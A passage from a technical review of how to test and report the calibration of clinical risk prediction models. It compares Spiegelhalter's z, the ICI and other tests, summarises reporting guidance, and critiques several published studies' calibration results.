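The 48 main scenarios combine four shapes for the relation between predictors and risk, event rates of 3%, 10% and 30%, and development samples of 200 to 3,000 people. Ten more scenarios add difficulties such as noise variables. In each scenario, five conventional methods and three pretrained neural networks (TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2) predicted the risks of 1,000 new patients, or 3,334 at the 3% event rate, so that about 100 or more events were expected.

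Because the true risks are known, Ebrahim could compute the true ICI of each set of predictions. This calculation doesn't use outcomes, so chance cannot raise the true ICI as it does an ordinary ICI. However, smoothing error still gave a perfect model a true ICI of 0.0008 to 0.0041. The smallest true ICI at which Ebrahim compared the tests was 0.01, so some predictions with that value may be better calibrated than it suggests.

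z held its type I error rate for all three networks, including TabPFN-3.5, when outcomes were drawn from each network's own predictions. It also did so when the predictions were the true risks. In that second check, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test and Stukel's test, which looks for errors in the shape of the logistic curve, had uneven error rates across scenarios. The Osius-Rojek test rejected too rarely, at 3.8%. Both studies ran z with the same author's R package, so the change from about 0% to about 5% is mainly due to the new outcomes.

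Results for the joint test that the calibration intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 changed even more. It had essentially no power in the July benchmark, where it was called Harrell's unreliability index. Ebrahim and El-Kotory attribute this to the curved errors in their scenarios, but the test statistic is also exactly 0 by construction on a development sample. In the later study, where it was called the Cox test, it was among the best.

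To compare the tests' power, Ebrahim estimated how often each rejects at a given true ICI.

| Test | Rejections at true ICI 0.01 | Rejections at true ICI 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cox, GiViTI and EDGE | 40% to 42% | 98% |
| Hosmer-Lemeshow | 35% | about 94% |

EDGE is a new test that groups patients by predicted risk and combines the groups' gaps between predicted and observed risk according to a few typical shapes of miscalibration. The le Cessie-van Houwelingen test had the highest power to detect small errors, 56% at a true ICI of 0.01, but it also needs the patients' characteristics.

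Spiegelhalter's test was among the four tests that detected miscalibration least often, along with the Osius-Rojek test, Stukel's test and the test of total observed against expected events. Ebrahim plots a curve for each but gives a rejection rate only for the test of total events, which rejected 66% of the time at a true ICI of 0.05. So z ranks below the Hosmer-Lemeshow test here, but these figures do not show by how much.

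The rejection rates are also averages over very different situations, so the Cox test's 40% is not the power to expect in any particular study. For example, if everyone had the average risk and every prediction were wrong by 0.01 in the same direction, the test of total events would reject in about 11% of samples at a 30% event rate, 18% at a 10% rate and 92% at a 3% rate. Power is highest at the 3% rate because an error of 0.01 is a third of the risk there and the samples are larger.

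### How much power z gives up

A short calculation shows when z should do worse than its rivals on a validation sample. Suppose the true log odds differ from the predicted log odds by a small amount *δ*, which may vary with the prediction. The gap between true and predicted risk is then about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*. Among tests that add up weighted gaps *y* − *p*, the most powerful for this error uses *δ* itself as the weight. Spiegelhalter's test uses 1 − 2*p* instead, and its efficiency compared with the best test is

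$$\rho^2 = \frac{\left[\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)(1-2p_i)\,\delta_i\right]^2}{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)(1-2p_i)^2 \;\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\delta_i^2}$$

*ρ*² is the squared correlation between the weight and the error, so it lies between 0 and 1. The test needs 1/*ρ*² times as many people as the best test to reach the same power.

The Cox test checks for errors in both intercept and slope, and needs about 1.2 times as many people as a test aimed at the right combination of the two. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test checks for any pattern of errors across groups, and needs about 1.5 times as many people with four groups and about twice as many with ten. The table gives the multiples for the four predictions in the running example.

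| Error in the log odds | z | Cox test | Hosmer-Lemeshow, four groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same for everyone | 3.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Too extreme, with the right total of events | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Proportional to 1 − 2*p* | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Spiegelhalter's test is the best of the three only in the last row. The errors in the running example are close to that pattern, so z has a smaller p-value there than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. But a model developed in one hospital and used in another often has errors like those in the first row, because the event rate differs.

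The documentation for calzone describes this weakness as limited power against "prevalence shift", a change in the event rate between populations. A summary table there goes further and states that z does not detect such a shift. That is nearly true if the predictions are spread evenly on both sides of 0.5. Suppose 500 people have a prediction of 0.2, 500 have a prediction of 0.8, and everyone's true odds are twice their predicted odds. Then z averages only 1.8, while the corresponding statistic for the total number of events averages 8.8.

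The warning does not apply to an uncommon disease. If all 1,000 people have a prediction of 0.05 and the true odds are again doubled, both statistics average 6.6. The two tests are identical here because the weight 1 − 2*p* is the same for everyone and cancels out of z. The closer the predictions are to 0, the less power z loses compared with the test of total events.

The table in calzone lists dependence on the bins, low power and the wrong error rate as drawbacks of the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. The first two fit the calculation above, since the test spreads its power over many possible patterns. The error rate depends on how the analyst runs the test. In Ebrahim's simulation, which used 10 degrees of freedom for ten groups, the overall error rates were 5.4% for TabICLv2 and 5.8% for Mitra-v2, although they varied more between scenarios than they should.

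### When a test, the slope and the ICI disagree

Ebrahim's study also shows how well a test result indicates the size of the error. One part evaluates a rule for updating a model. If the Cox test rejects, the analyst recalibrates the intercept and slope on 500 patients from the target population, then applies EDGE and flags the model if EDGE still rejects. Ebrahim counted a recalibrated model as inadequate if its true ICI was above 0.015, or 0.0045 when the event rate was 3%.

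Between 86% and 88% of the flagged models were inadequate, depending on the original model. The absence of a flag was much less informative. When the Cox test rejected and EDGE then did not, only 47% to 52% of the recalibrated models were adequate. Even with about 100 or more expected events, a model with a nonsignificant result from one of the more powerful tests had about an even chance of being worse than the limit. Spiegelhalter's test detects miscalibration less often, so a nonsignificant result from it would probably be even less reassuring.

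Large samples produce the opposite disagreement, in which a test rejects a model with a small ICI. In one of the study's real datasets, Ebrahim developed models on British patients in a stroke trial and validated them on patients from other countries. The share who died or were dependent at six months was 80% in one population and 55% in the other, and the models' ICIs were 0.20–0.22. Recalibration on 500 local patients reduced these to 0.014–0.023. For sepsis patients, where the event rate rose from 4.9% to 19%, recalibration reduced the ICI from 0.12–0.14 to 0.025–0.033. EDGE still rejected recalibrated models in 37% to 100% of the development subsamples, depending on the outcome. The rejections are correct, since some miscalibration remains, but the p-values alone do not show that recalibration removed most of it.

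These real-data ICIs are calculated from smoothed outcomes, unlike the true ICIs in the simulation, so they have the dependence on grouping or smoothing that Sadatsafavi and Petkau point out. The choice of smoother hardly matters for a fall from 0.20 to 0.02, but it could matter for differences of a few thousandths, such as those Ebrahim reports between some of the models on real data.

The calibration intercept and slope can also give a different verdict from the ICI. Ebrahim called a model weakly calibrated if three conditions held:

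- its average prediction was within 0.01 of the average true risk;
- its true calibration intercept was within 0.1 of 0;
- its true calibration slope was within 0.1 of 1.

With 3,000 development patients and a 10% event rate, TabICLv2 had an average true ICI of 0.0130 to 0.0134, within the study's limit of 0.015. But its predictions were weakly calibrated in only 8% to 13% of development samples. A penalised logistic regression had a true ICI of 0.006 to 0.009, and its predictions were weakly calibrated in 74% to 76% of samples.

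The cause again seems to be the network's default division of the log odds by 0.9. When Ebrahim turned this off, the share of weakly calibrated samples rose to between 62% and 71%. The setting moved the calibration intercept by about 0.2. This is twice the permitted error on the log-odds scale, but the change is small on the probability scale because most risks are low. Whether 0.013 is acceptable depends on the decision, but the intercept and slope, unlike the ICI, show that one simple correction would remove much of the error.

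The choice of measure also changes how often one method beats another. In 1,000 randomly drawn designs, Ebrahim compared each network with the penalised regression. The networks were better on the true ICI, with a margin of 0.01, in 25% to 38% of designs and worse in none. They were better on the slope, with a margin of about 10%, in 55% to 63% and worse in 4% to 5%. The networks' advantage on the ICI was mostly in small samples with many predictors.

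Part of the difference comes from the margins. In 12 of the 48 main scenarios, even the perfect model was only "equivalent" to the penalised regression by the ICI, because the regression's error was too small for any model to beat it by the full margin. The same happened with the slope in 17 scenarios. "Equivalent" in this study therefore does not mean equally well calibrated.

### Which findings rest on one group

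The two large simulations come from the same small group at Alexandria University. Ebrahim wrote both papers, the first with El-Kotory, and the R package that runs the tests. Ebrahim's master's thesis on tests for logistic regression, which El-Kotory and Osama Hussein supervised, favours the same five tests as the July benchmark, but it is not independent confirmation.

Ebrahim also devised EDGE, with Hussein and El-Kotory, and says so in the later study. This is a reason for caution about EDGE's advantage over the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which was 4 to 12 percentage points at the four true ICIs compared. The registration fixed the comparison and a margin of 2 points in advance, which limits how far the author's preferences could have shaped the result. The Cox and GiViTI tests, which are already established, had almost the same detection curves as EDGE, so an analyst could use either with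 almost no loss of power and without depending on a new method.

The calzone documentation gives some independent support for the finding that z has the right error rate on validation data. It describes the rate as right in many situations and reports a rate of 4.9% in its simulation.

The finding that z has less power than the Cox, GiViTI and Hosmer-Lemeshow tests has weaker support, because it comes from one simulation by one author. The calculation of *ρ*² makes this finding plausible for models whose predictions are too extreme or that are used in a population with a different event rate. It also implies that z should have more power than the Cox test whenever *ρ*² is above about 0.8, which a simulation could easily check.

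## Reporting the measures and judging a published result

Guidance on medical prediction models puts the calibration curve first, treats the ICI as an optional summary, and gives hypothesis tests such as Spiegelhalter's little or no role.

### What the guidance asks for

The most detailed guidance comes from STRATOS, an international initiative that advises on the statistical analysis of observational studies. In its overview, Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 measures and call four items essential:

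- the AUROC;
- a smoothed calibration plot;
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit;
- a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the event.

They rate the ICI "Not inadvisable, but not essential either", because it conceals the nature and direction of the miscalibration. The calibration intercept, the calibration slope and the ECE get the same rating. Spiegelhalter's z is not among the 32 measures. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends the same four items.

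Van Calster and colleagues also classify the ICI as strictly proper, meaning that only the correct probabilities give the best expected value. That seems too generous, because a model that predicts the overall event rate for everyone also has a true ICI of 0, even though it does not distinguish between people. Their simulation did not include such a model.

Their worked example is ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. In the 894 women, its ICI was 0.094 (95% interval 0.074 to 0.118). The average prediction was about 0.090 below the frequency of malignancy, so nearly all the errors were in the same direction. After they recalibrated the intercept and slope on the same women, the ICI fell to 0.014 (0.009 to 0.038). The recalibrated model's ECE was 0.017, but its bootstrap interval, which has the same upward bias as the ICI's, ran from 0.019 to 0.050 and did not contain the estimate.

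Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, give similar advice for external validation, which checks a model on data outside its development sample. They advise against the Hosmer-Lemeshow test because it depends on arbitrary groups and its p-value shows neither the size nor the direction of the errors. Spiegelhalter's z doesn't use groups, but its p-value has the same limitation. Riley and colleagues ask for a smoothed curve with a confidence interval, the calibration slope and intercept, and the ratio of observed to expected events, and they accept the ICI as a summary of the curve.

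One of their examples shows why they want all of these together. They developed a model on 2,188 patients to predict death after a heart attack and validated it on 38,642 others. The ratio of observed to expected deaths was 1.01 and the ICI was 0.017, but the slope was 0.72. The curve was close to the diagonal up to a predicted risk of about 0.15, but well below it at risks over 0.2. Dividing the patients into ten equal groups would have hidden most of this, because nine of the groups had average predictions below 0.2.

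The published intervals in this example look too narrow. The interval for the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.01 to 1.02, but with about 2,700 deaths, chance alone makes the total uncertain by nearly 4% in either direction. A second model, which predicts the recurrence of breast cancer, has an ICI of 0.109 with an interval from 0.107 to 0.112, based on only 686 patients. The intervals are probably too narrow because the calculation treated the fitted curve as known. A bootstrap that re-estimates the curve in every resample avoids this, so readers should check how a study obtained its interval.

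*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for reporting prediction studies. Researchers should justify the sample size, list every performance measure and plot with the reason for choosing it, and give performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. The checklist does not prescribe a calibration measure, but a p-value alone would not satisfy it because a p-value is not an estimate of performance.

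### A procedure for reporting calibration

These recommendations, together with the properties of z and the ICI, suggest the following order:

1. **Use validation data.** Give the number of people and events, and say how the data differ from the development sample.
2. **Draw the calibration curve.** Add a confidence band, and show the distribution of the predictions below it, separately for people with and without the event. Riley and colleagues recommend a square plot with undistorted axes, because stretching one axis can hide errors.
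3. **Give the intercept and slope with their intervals.** Say whether the intercept comes from a model with the slope fixed at 1. Some software estimates both together, and the intercept then means something different.
4. **Give the ICI with a bootstrap interval.** Name the smoother, its settings, and whether it uses probabilities or log odds. Add the average ICI that a perfectly calibrated model would have in a sample of this size, which simulation can provide.
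5. **Add z only if it has a purpose.** Give its value and sign, the two-sided p-value and the sample size, and say what question the test is meant to answer.

A study that reports the ICI has to state which smoother it used, because studies use that name, or a similar one, for different calculations, such as the 100-bin average in *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*.

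The z-statistic is a good way to check whether chance could explain a set of errors, and it doesn't require choosing a smoother. It is a poor choice as the only test, since other tests usually have more power.

For the 1,000 people in the running example, a report could read:

*We validated the model on 1,000 people, of whom 267 had the event against 260 expected. The calibration intercept, with the slope fixed at 1, was 0.05 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.22), and the slope was 0.92 (0.79 to 1.05). The ICI, calculated from the event frequencies in the four prediction groups, was 0.013 (bootstrap interval roughly 0.01 to 0.04). A perfectly calibrated model would average 0.018 in a sample of this size. To check whether chance could explain the errors, we calculated Spiegelhalter's z, which was +1.45 (two-sided p = 0.15). These data cannot distinguish the model from a perfectly calibrated one, but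 they also cannot rule out an average error of a few percentage points.*

Most published reports omit the last sentence, but readers need it to decide whether the study was large enough.

### Why there is no universal threshold for the ICI

*The use of individual and multilevel data*, a study on predicting who will complete colorectal cancer screening, describes an ICI of 0.013 in about 59,000 people as excellent. That may be right, but we can't tell from the ICI alone. In the Finnish suicide cohort, a model that gave everyone a risk of 0 would have a better ICI than 0.013.

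The harm from a given ICI also depends on where the errors lie relative to the treatment threshold. Before recalibration, ADNEX had an ICI of 0.094, larger than in almost any example here. The usual 10% threshold for advanced surgery implies that doctors accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer they treat. Net benefit uses the same exchange rate:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

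Here *t* is the threshold, true positives are people above it who have the event, and false positives are people above it who do not. With the original predictions, 578 women were above 10%, 414 of whom had a malignant tumour, so the net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.443. After recalibration, about 696 women were above the threshold and about 427 had a malignant tumour, for a net benefit of 0.444. Recalibration led to about 13 more cancers being found and about 105 more unnecessary operations, which nearly balance because a 10% threshold treats finding one cancer as worth nine unnecessary operations. The large fall in the ICI therefore made almost no difference to net benefit at this threshold, though it would still matter to a woman who wanted to know her own risk.

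A fixed limit would also be unfair to small studies. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people with an event rate of about 30%. The correct probabilities had an average ICI of 0.021, so a limit of 0.02 would reject the true model about half the time.

A low ICI does not guarantee good predictions either. In the same simulation, shifting most of the correct probabilities up or down by 0.04 at random raised the average ICI only from 0.021 to 0.025, because people with the same prediction then had true risks above and below it. The AUROC fell from 0.746 to 0.737.

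*Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems* reports a similar problem with the estimated calibration index, which averages squared gaps instead of absolute ones and runs from 0 to 100. Models with an index of only 1.67 could be poorly calibrated, so analysts should always draw the calibration curve. If the index is the mean squared gap multiplied by 100, a value of 1.67 looks small because of the squaring but corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points.

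Researchers who need a limit should base it on the treatment decision and set it before they see the results. They can ask how large an error near the treatment threshold must be to change what doctors do, compute the ICI in that range of predictions, and check that the sample is large enough to measure an error of that size. The limit will differ between models. Ebrahim, for example, set a lower limit for rare outcomes than for common ones.

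### Comparing ICIs

Two models are easiest to compare on the same people with the same smoother, by bootstrapping the difference between their ICIs. This is better than checking whether the models' separate intervals overlap, because the same chance variation in outcomes affects both models, and much of that error cancels in the difference. In Austin and Steyerberg's heart-attack study, the intervals for the linear logistic model and the random forest overlapped, but the interval for the difference excluded 0.

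In small samples, the estimated difference in ICI between two models is usually too small, because the ICI's upward bias is larger for the better-calibrated model. Van Calster and colleagues note that comparing models' calibration often takes more data than assessing a single model.

The choice between models should not rest on the ICI alone, because a model that predicts the event rate for everyone could have the lowest ICI. Van Calster and colleagues consider overall measures such as the Brier score more convenient for this choice, since they reflect both calibration and discrimination. The difference between two models' z-values is not a suitable alternative, because the denominator of z depends on each model's own predictions.

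Van Calster and colleagues advise against comparing models using results from different datasets. For the ICI, the main reason is that it depends on the distribution of the predictions. Suppose a model's predicted odds are half the true odds for everyone. In a screening population where every prediction is 0.02, the true risk is 0.039 and the ICI is 0.019. In a specialist clinic where every prediction is 0.40, the true risk is 0.57 and the ICI is 0.17. The miscalibration is the same in both settings, with a calibration intercept of 0.69, but the ICI is nine times as high in the clinic. Differences in sample size make such comparisons even less reliable.

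To compare two such studies, a reader can start with the calibration curves over the range of predictions that both populations share. The intercepts and slopes also help, since the distribution of the predictions affects them less.

### A misread sign in 73,414 people

Before judging a calibration result, a reader should check that the data are suitable. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 questions for this, covering the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. One common fault is data leakage, in which information from the development data gets into the evaluation and makes a model look better than it is.

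*Using Machine Learning to Evaluate the Value of Genetic Liabilities* reports hypertension models trained on 70% of 244,718 UK Biobank participants and tested on the other 73,414, so the development and test data were separate. The researchers interpret a negative z as meaning that predicted risks are too low, but this holds only for predictions above 0.5. About 48% of these participants had hypertension, so the predictions probably lay on both sides of 0.5.

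| Model | z | Calibration slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest, conventional risk factors | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Random forest, with all genetic variables | −5.64 | 1.06 |
| Random forest, ten selected variables | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Neural network, conventional risk factors | −14.39 | 1.18 |
| Neural network, with all genetic variables | −14.44 | 1.18 |

The slopes suggest that the neural networks' predictions are too close to 0.5, although the study's rule classifies the networks as underestimating risk. If this were the only error, slopes of 1.18 and 1.06 would give z values of about −15 and −5 in a sample of this size, both close to the reported values. This calculation assumes roughly normal log odds with the spread that an AUROC of 0.72 implies.

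The first neural network's p-value of 6.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ is overwhelming evidence of miscalibration, but the p-value is this small because the sample is very large. Under the same assumptions, the network's ICI would be only about 0.02.

The random forest with ten selected variables has a z of 0.10 and a p-value of 0.92, and the researchers call it well calibrated, but these results don't justify that conclusion. The researchers balanced the training data so that half the people had hypertension, compared with 48% in the test data. Such balancing normally raises the predicted odds, here by about 9%, which would make the predictions nearly two percentage points too high on average. The model would then predict about 1,400 more cases than occurred, a difference of roughly 11 standard deviations. This would barely change z, because errors in predictions above 0.5 cancel errors in predictions below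 it, and the slope would still be about 1.

The best random forest and the neural network could therefore have almost the same ICI, even though their p-values are 0.92 and 6.4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. The intercept and the ICI would show whether the two models differ much in calibration. The researchers used `val.prob`, which prints both, but they discuss only z, the slope and the Brier score.

### A p-value of 0.856

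In *Interpretable machine learning model for early prediction of deep vein thrombosis*, Spiegelhalter's test gave a p-value of 0.856 in the internal test set of 515 patients and 0.864 in 533 patients from another hospital. If these are two-sided, z was about 0.18 and 0.17 in absolute value. The Brier scores were therefore close to the values expected under perfect calibration, but calibration errors can cancel in z, and the internal test set had only about 78 events.

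The calibration intercept in the internal test set was −0.19, with a reported interval from −0.35 to −0.05. This interval excludes 0, which seems to contradict the p-value, but it is too narrow for 515 independent patients. It is 0.30 wide, and the width could not be below about 0.35 even if every patient had a risk of 0.5. Given the study's Brier score, the interval should run from about −0.43 to 0.05, which includes 0. Either the reported interval is wrong or it comes from more than 515 patients, so the intercept is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it first appears.

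The study's classification results raise a more serious problem. The researchers classed patients as high risk if their predicted risk was at least 0.5, and reported the shares of patients with and without a clot whom this rule classified correctly. We can use these shares to work out how many patients were classed as high risk.

| Patients | Predictions of 0.5 or more | Had a clot |
| --- | --- | --- |
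| Internal test set | 121 | 53 (44%) |
| Other hospital | 206 | 87 (42%) |

If the model were calibrated, at least half of these patients would have had a clot. At the other hospital, the reported intercept of 0.16 and slope of 0.87 imply a frequency of at least 54%, or 111 of the 206. Only 112 of all 533 patients had a clot, so that would leave about one clot among the other 327 patients, but 25 of them had one. The classification results and the calibration results therefore cannot both come from the same probabilities.

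A likely explanation is that the researchers balanced the training data. For all four models, accuracy in the training set equals, to within rounding, the simple average of the accuracies for patients with and without a clot. That happens when the two groups are the same size, but only 15% of the development cohort had a clot. Training on balanced data would make the predicted risks much too high. If the researchers calculated the calibration results from corrected probabilities, they should have reported the correction, which is an item on the checklist by Collins and colleagues.

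The article includes smoothed calibration curves with confidence bands, which is good practice. It omits the ICI, the value and sign of z, and a clear statement of which probabilities the researchers evaluated. The last omission matters most to doctors, because the study offers an online calculator and they need to know which probabilities it displays.

### Three rejections in 70 patients

*Performance of predictive scores for in-hospital mortality in surgical infective endocarditis* (Pavia-Velandia, Torres-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested three scores on 70 patients in Bogotá who had heart surgery for an infection of the heart's inner lining or valves. Twenty-one died in hospital. Spiegelhalter's test rejected calibration for all three scores, with p-values below 0.001.

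| Score | Intercept | Slope | Eavg | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RISK-E | 1.14 | 0.962 | 0.164 | 0.221 |
| EuroSCORE II | 1.16 | 0.821 | 0.198 | 0.228 |
| APORTEI | 1.75 | 1.425 | 0.158 | 0.212 |

The main conclusion, that the scores underestimated the risk of death, is convincing despite the small sample. The median predicted risk was about 8% for RISK-E and 7% for EuroSCORE II, but 30% of the patients died. The normal approximation for z is unreliable with so few expected deaths, but an exact calculation supports the same conclusion. If every patient had a true risk of 12%, roughly what RISK-E's intercept implies, the chance of 21 or more deaths would be about 1 in 20,000, compared with about 1 in 500,000 under the normal approximation.

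The errors are also large. Eavg, the ICI as calculated by `val.prob`, is between 0.158 and 0.198. By the rough formula for loess, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ICI of about 0.09 in a sample this small, so chance may account for part of these values but not all. Giving everyone a risk of 30% would have a Brier score of 0.210, better than any of the three scores, although the comparison is slightly unfair because 30% is the death rate of these same patients.

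The study does not support a ranking of the scores. Pavia-Velandia and colleagues call APORTEI the most miscalibrated because its intercept and slope are furthest from 0 and 1, but it has the lowest Eavg. The measures probably disagree because `val.prob` estimates the intercept and slope together. The intercept then describes the error at a predicted risk of 0.5, which few of these patients had, and a slope far from 1 changes it. An intercept with the slope fixed at 1 would have better measured how much each score underestimated risk.

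The slopes cannot separate the scores either. With 21 deaths, a 95% interval for a slope near 1 would extend about 0.6 in each direction, so RISK-E's 0.962 is compatible with anything from severe overfitting to predictions that are much too close together. Pavia-Velandia and colleagues give intervals for the AUROC but not for any calibration measure. They acknowledge that the calibration estimates should be interpreted cautiously because there were so few deaths.

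The report also lacks a calibration curve and the value of z, which must be positive here because most predictions were well below 0.5 and too low. With 70 patients, a smooth curve would be too uncertain to show much detail. A plot of the predictions for survivors and non-survivors, along with observed and expected deaths in two or three groups, would still have shown the underestimation more clearly than three p-values.
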